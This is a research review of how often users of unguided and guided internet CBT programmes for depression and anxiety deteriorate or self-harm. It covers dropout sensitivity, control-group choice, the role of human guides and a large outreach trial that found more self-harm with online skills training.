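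Karyotaki and colleagues filled in missing scores with multiple imputation, which predicts each one from the scores of similar people who stayed. This assumes that people who left did about as well as people who stayed and had similar recorded characteristics. Among users who gave a final score, 6.1% had deteriorated. After imputation, the rate for all users was 5.8%, which implies that only about 5% of those who left deteriorated in the imputed data, a slightly lower rate than among those who stayed.

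That is probably too optimistic. Karin, Crane and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors, Outcomes, and Statistical Solutions of Missing Cases in Web-Based Psychotherapy*, studied 6,701 patients who took a five-lesson iCBT course at an Australian clinic. At the end of treatment, 36% gave no score. Final scores were missing for 10% of people who completed all five lessons and 95% of those who completed only one. People who did fewer lessons also improved less. Statistical methods that did not account for the number of lessons completed underestimated the missing patients' final symptoms by as much as 39%. These results make it hard to believe that people who leave do as well as people who stay, although they concern smaller improvement, not deterioration.

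So how badly would the missing users have to have done to erase the difference between the groups? Start with the rates among people who gave a final score, 6.1% of users and 9.1% of controls. Suppose that controls who left deteriorated at the same 9.1% as controls who stayed, so that the whole control group has a rate of 9.1%. Let x be the rate among users who left. The two groups come out equal when:

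0.716 × 6.1% + 0.284 × x = 9.1%

The users who stayed contribute 4.37 points, so those who left must contribute the other 4.73. Dividing 4.73 by 0.284 gives x ≈ 16.7%.

This is 2.7 times the rate among users who stayed. About 97 of the 1,590 users who stayed had deteriorated. For the whole programme group to reach 9.1%, the total would have to be 202, so 105 of the 630 who left would have to have deteriorated without the study recording it. In that case, 52% of the users who got worse would have left the study, compared with 26% of everyone else. The protective effect would therefore disappear if getting worse doubled a user's chance of leaving but had no such effect among controls. That could well happen with software that nobody is supervising.

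The last condition matters, however, since people in control groups may also leave because they feel worse. If dropouts in both groups had deteriorated at the same rate, that rate would have to be above 40% to make the groups' overall deterioration rates equal, because the dropout rates are not very far apart.

It would take much less to make the result inconclusive. The confidence interval for the published odds ratio would begin to include "no difference" if roughly 9% or 10% of the users who left had deteriorated. That is about the same rate as in the control groups, and a person who quits a programme after one module has in effect had no treatment. The trials are therefore strong evidence against a large net harm but only moderate evidence that unguided programmes prevent deterioration.

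Leaving people out of the analysis can change the result of a small trial. In *Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Social Anxiety Disorder*, Matsumoto, Hamatani and colleagues (2024) assigned 38 Japanese students to an unguided programme and analysed the 31 who took part and used it. Two of the 31 got worse, compared with 9 of 38 untreated students. If the seven students left out had all got worse, the programme group would have matched the untreated group at 9 of 38.

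Some researchers report this worst case themselves. *Internet- and mobile-based anxiety and depression interventions for children and adolescents* describes a trial in which 3% of the young people who completed treatment had deteriorated. The rate rose to 12.1% when the researchers counted everyone with a missing score as deteriorated. In another trial, the rate was zero in both groups, but counting missing scores the same way raised it to 11% in the group using the programme and left it at zero in the other. These worst-case rates are unrealistically high because many people leave for other reasons, but they show how much the results depend on assumptions about missing scores. Only three of the studies in that review (15.8%) reported on deterioration.

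### Waiting lists and usual care

The choice of control group makes as much difference as dropout. Karyotaki and colleagues divided their 13 trials into the four that used usual care and the nine that used a waiting list or another control:

| Control condition | Trials | Odds ratio | Odds ratio without imputed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 4 | 0.76 (0.51–1.13) | 0.85 (0.50–1.44) |
| Waiting list, attention placebo or no treatment | 9 | 0.51 (0.35–0.75) | 0.43 (0.27–0.70) |

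The apparent protection is smaller when the programmes are compared with usual care, and could be zero. If 9.1% of people in usual care deteriorated, an odds ratio of 0.76 would put the rate among users at 7.1%, with an interval from 4.9% to 10.2%. The difference between the two kinds of trial could be due to chance (p = 0.16, or 0.06 without the imputed scores). The trials that recruited partly or wholly through primary care have the same odds ratio and interval as the usual-care trials, so they are evidently the same four trials. If the difference is real, these data therefore can't show whether the programmes offered less protection because the controls had better care or because patients who come through a doctor differ from people who answer an advertisement.

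There is good reason to doubt that waiting lists are a fair comparison, though, because people on them may put off looking for help, and researchers sometimes ask them to. In the 2024 social anxiety trial, the untreated students agreed to avoid information about cognitive behavioural therapy. In a later trial by the same group, *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* (2026), Matsumoto, Hamatani and colleagues asked people on the waiting list to avoid face-to-face therapy and information about social anxiety for six months.

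Evidence on benefit also suggests that waiting lists are an easy comparison. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* pooled 168 trials and found a clear advantage over usual care for only two of the eight conditions, depression and insomnia.

The right comparison depends on what the user would otherwise have done. The waiting-list figure is more relevant for someone who would have had no care, provided the researchers did not discourage people from seeking help. If the user would have seen a doctor, the usual-care figure applies, and the evidence does not show that an unguided programme lowers that person's risk of getting worse.

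### What happens after the trial ends

Most of these comparisons stop within four months, often because the people on the waiting list then receive the programme, which leaves no untreated group. A user who improves by then but relapses in month six is therefore still counted as a success.

In the MindDoc trial, the difference in deterioration between the two groups had almost disappeared by six months. The rates were then 9% with the app and 10.1% without it, a gap of 1.1 points, down from 5.1 points earlier. Perhaps the app only helped users improve sooner, and the controls later caught up. But only 40% of the app group and 59% of the controls gave data at six months, so the gap could also have narrowed because of who was still responding.

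The 2026 trial by Matsumoto's group also lasted six months. It compared a digital programme and a printed self-help book with a waiting list in 252 students who were anxious about being looked at, and counted a rise of at least 28% on a social anxiety scale as deterioration. Deterioration rates with either form of self-help did not differ clearly from those on the waiting list at any point. At three months, deterioration was 9.4 percentage points less common in the digital group, but the interval ran from 21.2 points less common to 2.4 points more common. By the end of the five-week programme, scores were missing for 30% of the digital group, 10.7% of the book group and 7.5% of the waiting list. When the researchers assumed that students with missing scores had done considerably worse than the others, some of the digital programme's average benefits were no longer statistically significant,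 but the book's still were.

### People the trials turned away

Trials of unguided programmes screen their participants, but most products on sale do not screen their users. Kerber and colleagues excluded people with severe depression or anxiety, acute suicidal thoughts, or a history of bipolar disorder, psychosis or addiction, and anyone in psychotherapy or planning to start it. The 2026 student trial excluded everyone with a mental disorder or a past suicide attempt. During that trial, the researchers learned that one participant on the waiting list had not disclosed earlier attempts, and they removed this person from the analysis. Screening questionnaires depend on honest answers, and removing such people afterwards makes the analysed group healthier than the group that enrolled.

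The depression trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled were more varied. One admitted only people below the severe range on the BDI-II, and another excluded anyone who met the diagnostic criteria for depression. A third required a PHQ-9 score of at least 15, so the dataset includes some people with severe symptoms. But most participants came from the general community, and Karyotaki and colleagues warn against applying the results to patients in clinics.

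Screening probably lowers the raw rate of deterioration, because it excludes people whose condition is unstable. It could either raise or lower excess deterioration. High-risk people might benefit more than others from a programme, or they might suffer lasting damage from an exercise that most users find merely unpleasant. The trials include too few high-risk people to determine which is the case.

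### Use outside trials

Rates from ordinary services could help check the trial results, but they differ and rarely cover unguided programmes alone. *Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* reports an average deterioration rate of 2.9%, with an interval from 1.9% to 4.3%. The average comes from the seven studies that reported deterioration, fewer than half of those in the review, and includes programmes with coaches. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* found a rate of 3.8% in a German service for depression and stress that offered several levels of guidance. The service referred people to more intensive care if their symptoms worsened, which may have helped keep the rate low.

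An estimate for England's talking therapies services is far higher. About 16% of patients who used low-intensity iCBT, the lighter of the services' two levels of treatment, deteriorated. Differences in patients, in how deterioration was defined and in how many people gave a final score could all contribute to the gap. The English services collect a score at every session, so they also count people who get worse and then leave.

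None of these services had an untreated comparison group, so their rates cannot show whether users got worse more often than they would have without the programme. A programme with a 3% rate could still be harmful if its users were likely to recover anyway, and one with a 16% rate could be helpful if its users were already in decline.

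## Whether human guidance lowers the risk

In trials, people who use a guided programme deteriorate less often than people without one. It is much less certain that they deteriorate less often than people who use an unguided programme. Few trials have both compared the two formats directly and counted how many people got worse, and those trials were too small to settle the question.

### Deterioration in trials of guided programmes

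The main evidence is an individual participant data meta-analysis by Ebert and colleagues, which covered 2,079 people with depression in 18 trials. At the end of treatment, 3.36% of people in the guided groups had reliably deteriorated, compared with 7.60% of controls. The relative risk, which compares the two rates within each trial before pooling, was 0.47 (0.29–0.75). Ebert and colleagues report that 43 people would need to use a guided programme to prevent one case of deterioration, although the difference between the two pooled rates gives about 24.

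The guidance was modest. In most trials, a therapist or coach sent feedback after each module or a message every week. One trial offered regular contact only up to the second session. After that, the clinician responded if users asked for help or their scores got worse.

The protection may not last. In five comparisons that followed people for another one to four months, the relative risk was the same, but its interval was 0.20 to 1.42. In the four comparisons with follow-up of six months or more, 6.0% of users and 5.3% of controls had deteriorated (relative risk 1.17, 0.49–2.87). These intervals are so wide that guidance could have had a lasting benefit or none.

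### Comparing the guided and unguided rates

This 3.4% is 2.4 percentage points lower than the 5.8% that Karyotaki and colleagues found with unguided programmes, but guidance may not account for all of the difference. The control groups also differed by 1.5 points, even though the people in them had neither a programme nor a guide.

| | Guided programmes | Unguided programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Users who deteriorated | 3.4% | 5.8% |
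| Controls who deteriorated | 7.6% | 9.1% |
| Excess deterioration | −4.2 points | −3.3 points |
| Relative risk, all trials | 0.47 (0.29–0.75) | 0.64 (0.48–0.84) |
| Relative risk, without usual-care or active control groups | 0.45 (0.27–0.75) | 0.53 (0.37–0.77) |

The relative risks for unguided programmes are conversions from the published odds ratios, and they assume that 9.1% of controls deteriorated.

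The guided and unguided trials also recruited different people. Eleven of the 21 guided comparisons required a confirmed diagnosis of major depression, while one unguided trial excluded anyone with that diagnosis. Some unguided trials probably used a stricter threshold, which could hide a difference between the formats.

Relative risks are a fairer comparison because each trial has its own controls, measured in the same way. The relative risk is 0.47 for guided programmes and 0.64 for unguided ones. The ratio of the two is 0.73, which suggests that the relative risk is about a quarter lower with guidance. The interval around this ratio runs from about 0.42 to 1.27, so there may be no difference.

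Some of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of control group. All but four of the guided comparisons used waiting lists, and programmes look more protective when compared with waiting lists than with usual care. Excluding the unguided trials with usual care and the four guided comparisons that gave controls a discussion group or brief support leaves relative risks of 0.45 and 0.53, a small difference given how imprecise the estimates are.

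### Education as a risk factor

Ebert and colleagues tested whether guided programmes protected some people more than others. The only characteristic that made a significant difference was education:

| Education | Guided users who deteriorated | Controls who deteriorated | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.2% | 6.3% | 1.72 (0.53–5.61) |
| Medium or high | 3.7% | 8.1% | 0.39 (0.22–0.68) |

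A guided programme did not clearly protect people with little education. The interval is too wide to tell whether it lowered or raised their risk.

The difference between the two education groups was significant (p = 0.03), but education was one of twelve characteristics tested. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. Rozental's group found a similar pattern among treated patients, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The unguided trials could neither confirm nor rule out such a pattern.

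Ebert and colleagues, like Rozental, suspect that people with less education find self-help material harder to follow. They add that this difficulty may make people lose hope. They also note that this group often has lower incomes, worse physical health and less support. Simpler texts might help if the problem is reading, but probably not if it is poverty or illness.

Neither explanation is a reason to turn these people away. They responded to treatment about as often as others, and Ebert and colleagues estimate that guided programmes caused about nine of them to improve for each additional one who deteriorated. The researchers recommend closer monitoring instead. Weekly feedback from a therapist did not clearly protect this group, so a deployer shouldn't assume that a little human contact is enough.

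### Trials that compare the two formats directly

Randomly assigning people to the same programme with or without a guide avoids most of these problems. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues, 2021) used network meta-analysis, which includes indirect evidence, to combine trials of this kind with trials that had tested only one format. Guided iCBT reduced PHQ-9 depression scores by 3.3 points more than waiting lists did, and unguided iCBT by 2.5 points more, so guidance should reduce scores by about another 0.8 points.

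The network included 8,107 people from 36 trials, and its estimate was 0.8 points in favour of guidance (0.2–1.4). The five trials that compared the formats directly gave a similar but less certain estimate of 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. Six months after people joined, the difference was 0.1 points, and after twelve months it was zero.

Guidance helped people whose PHQ-9 depression scores were 10 or more at the start, but made little or no difference to those who scored from 5 to 9. For an unemployed, single 35-year-old woman with a starting score of 25, the model predicts that guidance would lower the final score by a further 2.2 points (0.8–3.6). It predicts no benefit for a 65-year-old man with a starting score of 8 who is in a relationship.

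The network meta-analysis did not report deterioration rates, but a rough calculation shows how an average benefit of this size might affect them. Suppose that 5.8% of unguided users deteriorate, meaning their scores rise by at least 6 points. Suppose also that scores fall by 5 points on average, as they did in these trials, and that the changes follow a bell curve. If guidance lowered everyone's score by a further 0.8 points, about 4.6% would deteriorate. A trial would need about 5,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Detecting a larger difference, 3.4% versus 5.8%, would still take about 1,200 people per group, which is more than the largest direct comparison had in total.

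Two smaller trials did count how many people got worse in each format:

| Problem treated | What counted as worse | Guided | Unguided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Reliable rise in loneliness | 2 of 98 (2.0%) | 5 of 97 (5.2%) |
| Persistent physical symptoms | Rise of at least 50% in symptoms | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 8 of 78 (10.3%) |

*Efficacy of an Internet-based self-help intervention with human guidance or automated messages* compared a guided group with an unguided group that received automated messages. *Guided versus unguided internet-administered emotional awareness and expression therapy*, by Maroti, Ljungdahl and colleagues (2026), compared the therapy with and without guidance. Fewer guided users got worse in both trials, but neither difference was statistically significant. Pooling the trials gives an odds ratio of about 0.53, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.37. Between 29% and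 34% of each group gave no final score, so the true numbers could be quite different.

Maroti and colleagues also found a possible harm outside the programme's target, which a count based on physical symptoms alone would have missed. Their programme asks people to write about traumatic or stressful experiences. By the end of treatment, the unguided group's average score for post-traumatic stress had risen from 17.9 to 22.2 on a scale from 0 to 80, while the guided group's had hardly changed. The adjusted difference was 6.2 points (0.7–11.7), but it had almost disappeared ten weeks later. Post-traumatic stress was one of several secondary outcomes, so the difference could be due to chance, but it might also be expected when people do emotionally demanding exercises without support.

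In *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, Wahlund, Spångberg and colleagues (2025) asked trial participants about adverse events every week for five weeks. The 28 people in the guided group made 17 reports and the 27 in the unguided group made 21. Increased worry was the most common complaint in both groups, with 9 and 10 reports respectively. Only the unguided group reported increased stress (7 times) or depressive symptoms (3 times), and only the guided group reported pain sensitivity. All the events were mild and temporary. The counts do not show how many people were affected, because one person could report the same problem in several weeks. The paper does not give deterioration rates.

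### Whether guided programmes still work better

Recent evidence also shows that guidance adds less benefit than researchers once expected. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* compared guided and unguided programmes across its 168 trials. After adjusting for the type of treatment, control group and other features, it found that unguided programmes did worse by 0.05 standard deviations, a negligible difference that was not statistically significant. *Do the effects of internet-delivered cognitive-behavioral therapy (i-CBT) last after a year* (2024) pooled 154 trials with follow-ups of at least twelve months and found no significant difference between the formats wherever there were enough trials to compare them. It also reports "suboptimal" outcomes in 9.3% of guided users and 10.8% of controls, but had too few self-guided trials to calculate a figure for self-guided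 users.

Guides may still be necessary. In the synthesis across eight disorders, a programme counted as unguided even if it sent automated reminders. Programmes with no encouragement at all had smaller effects, for example 0.47 standard deviations for depression, compared with 0.62 for all digital programmes. Many participants also had contact with a clinician who confirmed their diagnosis. In two trials that compared guided and unguided versions of the same programme, the gaps were 0.27 and 0.48 standard deviations, much larger than 0.05.

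One of these two tested Selfapy, a German programme for depression. The trial's main report, *Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Depressive Disorders*, found no significant difference between the versions, while *Working alliance and its link to guidance in an internet-based intervention* reports a difference of 0.20 (−0.04 to 0.45). So even within a single trial, the apparent value of guidance depends on how analysts calculate it.

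### What a guide does

A guide might prevent harm by encouraging people to continue, correcting exercises they have misunderstood, noticing when they get worse or referring them to other care. Researchers have tested encouragement in some detail, but they mostly assume that the other three help.

People complete more of a programme when they have a guide. In the network meta-analysis, among trials that reported completion, guided users completed 76% of the sessions on average and unguided users 54%. In the loneliness trial, the guided group opened about as many modules as the group with automated messages, but spent 563 minutes in the programme, compared with 370 minutes for the automated-message group. *Working alliance and adherence mediate the effect of guidance* describes a Swiss trial that tested four additions to a programme for depression: a guide, a diagnostic interview, a motivational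 module and automated emails. Only the guide significantly improved outcomes. According to the mediation analysis, this was both because guided users used the programme more and because of their relationship with the guide.

In the unguided trials, people who completed more modules were no less likely to deteriorate, so encouraging people to persist would not necessarily prevent deterioration. It could even be harmful if the exercises are making someone worse.

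Encouragement may also keep people answering questionnaires. In the Selfapy trial, 12.6% of the guided group had dropped out by the end of treatment, compared with 22.7% of the unguided group. This difference could make the unguided version look safer than it is. But *Self‐Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* pooled 11 comparisons and found almost identical dropout with and without a guide.

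The evidence for correcting mistakes is weaker. In *How individuals change during internet‐based interventions for depression*, Zagorscak, Heinrich and colleagues (2019) assigned 1,089 people to the same programme with either standard feedback on each module or feedback that a counsellor had written for them. According to the report on the Selfapy trial, the 2019 trial also found no significant difference in benefit, which suggests that catching individual mistakes does not matter a great deal. The result does not rule out an effect on the few people who misuse an exercise badly enough to get worse.

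*Testing the Efficacy of a Web-Based Intervention for Loss and Bereavement* describes a participant who went through all the modules of a grief programme in quick succession, against the researchers' advice, and became more distressed. A psychotherapist telephoned, discussed ways to relieve the stress and suggested pausing the programme. The distress eased, though it might have done so without this help, and the person stayed in the trial. The researchers learned about the distress because the participant told them, and someone who kept quiet might have got no help.

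Noticing a decline early is probably the most important safety function, but the trials can hardly test it because researchers must protect every participant. Maroti and colleagues measured physical symptoms every week in both groups, and unguided participants could contact a research coordinator if they were in crisis or getting much worse. Wahlund and colleagues gave their unguided group and the waiting list a telephone number for the same purpose. These trials therefore compared weekly feedback plus a safety net with a safety net alone. An unguided product without a safety net could be riskier than the unguided programmes in these trials.

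Guides also need data on how users are doing, because otherwise they know only what users choose to write. The protocol for *The EVIDENT-trial*, a German trial of the programme deprexis, describes a "therapist cockpit" that shows guides how much a person has used the programme and how their symptoms have changed. Regular contact can also make guided programmes look worse, because users have more opportunities to mention a problem. Wahlund and colleagues gave both groups the same weekly questionnaire, which is therefore a fairer way to compare adverse events than counting what people tell their guides.

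Referral is largely untested as a way to prevent deterioration. *The Evaluation of the GET.ON Nationwide Web-Only Treatment Service* covers a service that referred users who got worse, but the evaluation had no comparison group that went without referral. The closest evidence concerns adding support before treatment fails. Wahlund and colleagues suggest starting people on an unguided programme and increasing the therapist's involvement for those at risk of not benefiting. They cite a 2019 randomised trial by Forsell and colleagues that tested this strategy in people with insomnia. That trial aimed to prevent treatment failure, which is much more common than deterioration, so it can't establish that early support stops people from getting worse.

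### Automated reminders and support on demand

Automated messages can replace some of a guide's encouragement. The loneliness trial cites a pooled analysis in which human guidance was only 0.11 standard deviations (0.03–0.19) more effective than automated guidance. The gap in the trial was much larger, at 0.42. Loneliness may be a special case, since contact with another person could relieve it directly.

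Evidence on whether reminders prevent deterioration is very limited. Titov, Dear and colleagues (2013), in *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment*, assigned 257 people to an eight-week course with automated emails, the same course without them or a waiting list. At the 12-month follow-up, up to 3.3% of people who got the emails scored at least 5 points higher on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 than before treatment, compared with up to 5.0% of those who did not, a difference of perhaps two people in groups of this size. Among participants with both anxiety and depression, the rate was higher with the emails (3.0%) than without them (1.8%).

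Human contact does not always have a measurable benefit. In *Internet-Based CBT for Depression with and without Telephone Tracking*, a trial at a national helpline, adding telephone tracking to an online programme made no significant difference to depression. *Internet-delivered unguided psychodynamic vs. cognitive behavior therapy for anxiety and depression symptoms* tested a discussion forum where users could support one another. The forum did not improve outcomes, and there was a hint that it made them slightly worse.

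On-demand support, in which a coach replies only when a user asks, costs less than weekly feedback. In the GET.ON service, people with on-demand support improved no more than those with none, while people who got regular, partly standardised feedback did better. The service did not assign people to these formats at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some users deteriorated in every format. Depression and anxiety can stop people from asking for help, so a deployer who relies on on-demand support still needs a way to find users who are getting worse and have not asked.

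## Self-harm and other serious events

A symptom score can show that someone feels worse, but it is a poor way to count suicides, self-harm and hospital admissions. Only one of the nine PHQ-9 questions is about thoughts of death or self-harm. A user who goes from having no such thoughts to having them nearly every day gains 3 points, which is the most one question can add and half of what counts as reliable deterioration. People who are in hospital or have died return no questionnaire, so the worst outcomes are among the missing scores.

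Serious events are also rare. The review *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* found only one study that reported suicide deaths. Nobody in either group died by suicide during the 12 months, so the reviewers could draw no conclusion about mortality. When an event occurs, its cause is usually unclear, because people with suicidal thoughts may harm themselves with or without a programme. Detecting this kind of harm requires very large groups, a fair comparison and records that do not depend on the user's reply, and one trial of an online programme had all three.

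### A trial with 18,882 outpatients

*Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, 2022) tested two programmes in four American health systems, whose clinics routinely gave patients the PHQ-9. Software picked out adults who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the past 14 days. It randomly assigned them to an offer of online skills training, an offer of care management, or usual care. The researchers did not ask for consent beforehand. They never contacted the usual-care group, and people in the other two groups could decline the offer.

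The skills came from dialectical behaviour therapy, a structured treatment with individual and group sessions. The trial's protocol, *Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016), describes four modules: mindfulness, observing a painful emotion without judging it, acting against the urge an emotion brings, and paced breathing. People could take the modules in any order, and each had videos, exercises and worksheets.

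Coaches with a master's degree in a mental health field wrote to people after each visit to the website. People who stayed away got a reminder every month at first and later every two months, according to a 2021 presentation by Simon and Shortreed, *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*. The coaches' job was to encourage practice, not to provide therapy, so the programme falls between guided and unguided. Care managers, by contrast, regularly asked people about their suicide risk and recommended follow-up appointments.

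Few people used the skills programme for long. About 39% ever visited the website or had contact with a coach, 12% were still doing so after three months, and 2% after nine.

The researchers took outcomes from health records, insurance claims and death certificates, so they could count self-harm among people who had ignored every invitation. They compared the groups as assigned, including people who had not taken part.

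| | Usual care | Care management | Skills training |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 6,187 | 6,230 | 6,227 |
| Self-harmed within 18 months | 162 (3.10%) | 172 (3.27%) | 206 (3.92%) |
| Hazard ratio, any self-harm | – | 1.07 (0.84–1.37) | 1.29 (1.02–1.64) |
| Hazard ratio, death or hospital admission from self-harm | – | 1.03 (0.71–1.51) | 1.34 (0.94–1.91) |
| Hazard ratio, broader definition | – | 1.10 (0.92–1.33) | 1.17 (0.97–1.41) |

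The hazard ratio compares how quickly events accumulated in each group with how quickly they accumulated in usual care. The intervals are 97.5%, stricter than the usual 95%, because the trial made two main comparisons. The percentages are higher than the counts divided by the group sizes, evidently because they allow for the more than a quarter of participants who left their health plan or died of other causes before 18 months. The abstract gives 3.27% for usual care too, which looks like a slip, since Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022) gives 3.10%.

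About 8 more people per 1,000 harmed themselves when offered skills training. If the invitation alone had no effect, the whole increase occurred among the 39% who engaged, which would mean about 21 more per 1,000 of them.

### Why the offer might have raised the risk

The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that, in both programmes, risk was highest among people who started and stopped within three months, and lowest among those who actively declined. This fits the idea that a disappointing programme discourages people, and the National Elf Service, a British website that reviews mental health research, quotes the researchers' suggestion that some patients may have "become more discouraged". But the same pattern appeared with care management, which did not clearly raise risk overall, so people in crisis may simply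 be more likely to try a programme and give up.

Gregory Simon, who led the trial, also blames the lack of real-time feedback. The coaches could not tell how a patient had received a message, so they might keep writing to someone who found the messages unhelpful. The National Elf Service review suggests that four skills taken out of a full treatment, with no in-person contact, may be less effective and less acceptable to patients. According to a summary from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, offering the programmes to people who weren't looking for them may itself have been unhelpful.

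Nobody has tested these explanations. The trial provides some evidence against another explanation, that the programme replaced better care, because the groups used other mental health services about equally over the first 12 months.

### How far to trust the result

The lower end of the main interval is 1.02, just above the value of 1 that would mean no difference. Simon and Shortreed also considered whether the programme had changed how much self-harm was recorded rather than how much occurred. Someone in contact with a coach might be more willing to go to hospital after self-harm, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate.

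The two secondary analyses were meant to check this. One looked at severe self-harm, after which people have less choice about seeking care, so a difference in care-seeking should matter less. The hazard ratio was no smaller, at 1.34, but there were fewer events and the interval includes 1. The other used a broader definition that added certain injuries and poisonings not originally coded as self-harm, which should reduce any effect of patients' openness about their intent. The ratio fell to 1.17, which could mean that part of the original difference came from how events were recorded, or that unrelated accidents diluted a real effect.

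The trial is therefore moderate evidence of harm and stronger evidence against a useful benefit. The researchers had hoped to cut self-harm by a quarter, a ratio of about 0.75, and all three intervals for skills training exclude a reduction that large. In an editorial quoted by Psychiatric News Alert, Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon argue that the delivery of the programmes may have failed, rather than the therapies behind them. That is a reasonable defence of dialectical behaviour therapy, but users experience the therapy and its delivery together.

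According to the trial's protocol, reviewing suicide attempts one at a time could not establish their cause, so a safety monitoring board compared the groups' rates three times a year. An ethics committee had ruled that these interim checks could not include people who had actively refused a programme. At the last check, the analysts found a signal, a pattern that suggests harm and calls for investigation. When they added the refusers back, the signal fell below the threshold, and the board recommended that the trial continue.

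Excluding people who refused the invitation biased the comparison. They had the lowest risk, and only the programme groups received invitations, so removing them made those groups look worse than usual care. Simon and Shortreed now recommend including everyone who was randomised. A deployer that compared active users with all non-users would introduce the same kind of bias, though it could go in either direction depending on who stops using the product.

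### Programmes that reduce suicidal thoughts

Büscher and colleagues (2022) found more favourable results when they pooled individual records from nine trials of iCBT designed for people with suicidal thoughts. *The efficacy of cognitive behavioral therapy on reducing suicidal symptoms among adults* reports that suicidal thoughts reliably improved in 40.5% of users and 27.3% of controls, and reliably worsened in 2.8% of users and 5.1% of controls.

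These results have the usual weaknesses of symptom scores. About 44% of users and 33% of controls gave no score at the end of treatment, and most of the trials used waiting lists as controls. Later estimates of the average benefit are also small. *Digital Interventions for Symptoms of Borderline Personality Disorder* pooled 18 estimates and found a reduction in suicidal thoughts of 0.13 standard deviations (0.01–0.25). *Digital Interventions for Suicide Prevention* found a reduction of 0.11 (0.00–0.23) across 16 trials with 5,426 participants. The programmes in that review did better than waiting lists, but not significantly better than usual care or active controls.

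Fewer suicidal thoughts do not necessarily mean fewer suicide attempts. Büscher and colleagues could analyse attempts in only three trials, with 864 people. Their estimate converts to an odds ratio of about 1.10, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.85. This interval includes both a substantial benefit and an increase larger than the one in Simon's trial, so the two studies do not contradict each other on behaviour.

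People in most of the pooled trials had volunteered for a full course of therapy, whereas Simon's team sent a brief programme to people who had not asked for it. A programme could reduce suicidal thoughts among volunteers and still do harm when a health system offers it to everyone.

There is some evidence that online treatment can reduce self-injury. Psychiatric News Alert (2023) reports on a trial by Johan Bjureberg and colleagues in adolescents diagnosed with non-suicidal self-injury, which is deliberate self-injury without intent to die. Those who received online emotion regulation therapy may have been less likely to injure themselves than those in usual care. Self-injury is common among people with this diagnosis, so a trial needs far fewer participants to study it than to study suicide attempts.

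There is even less evidence for ordinary depression programmes. In 2023, Sander, Beisemann and colleagues wrote in *Effects of digital cognitive behavioral therapy for depression on suicidal thoughts* that little was known about how these programmes affect suicidal thoughts and behaviour, and set out a plan to pool the data.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between self-harm rates of 3.1% and 3.9%, using the usual 5% significance level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

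(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 0.031 and 0.039, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0675 ÷ 0.000064, or about 8,300 people per group.

Simon's trial had about 6,200 participants per group and a stricter significance level, so it would have detected a difference of this size only a little over half the time. When a study is this unlikely to detect an effect, results that do reach significance tend to overstate it, so the true hazard ratio may well be below 1.29.

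The 13 depression trials that Karyotaki and colleagues pooled had less than a quarter of the 16,600 participants needed across two groups. The calculation also assumes that participants are at high risk. If 0.1% of a product's users would ordinarily have a serious event, detecting a rise to 0.126%, about the same relative increase, would take roughly 260,000 people per group. No trial of an unguided programme is likely to be that large, but a widely used product has enough users for such a comparison.

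### What a trial with no events shows

Many trials are so small that they record no serious events. If each user has a probability p of a serious event, the probability of seeing none among 300 users is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. When p is 1%, a 300-person trial would record no serious events about 5% of the time.

By the rule of three, if nobody in a group of n people has had an event, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. For 300 users the limit is 1%, or 10,000 events among a million similar users. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, a study would have to follow 30,000 users and find no events.

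The rule assumes that researchers would have learned of every event. If their methods detect only half of events, the limit for 300 users doubles to 2%. The limit also applies to the rate of all events, including those the product did not cause.

### When trials exclude the people most at risk

The rule of three applies only to people like those in the trial. Many trials, including those of Novego and MindDoc, excluded people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or bipolar disorder. Even *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, a trial for people with suicidal thoughts, excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past month or had ever been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

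Researchers have good reason to be careful, because they may be unable to reach an online participant in a crisis. But *Do Nonsuicidal Severely Depressed Individuals with Diabetes Profit from Internet-Based Guided Self-Help?* points out that no scientific evidence supports any specific set of exclusion criteria.

Some protocols also remove people during the trial. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* describes a trial that screens out people at risk of suicide before it starts and withdraws anyone who later reports suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire. If the portal caused such thoughts, the people affected would be removed from the study. Readers could see the harm only if the researchers reported withdrawals, and the reasons for them, separately for each group.

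Trials can also provide protection that a released product lacks. In *Smartphone-based intervention for postpartum depressive symptoms (Smart-e-Moms)*, staff call participants within 24 hours on weekdays if their answers suggest self-harm. The protocol plans no data monitoring committee, so safety depends partly on this screening and follow-up. If the app were released without the calls, the trial would have tested a safer service than the one people used.

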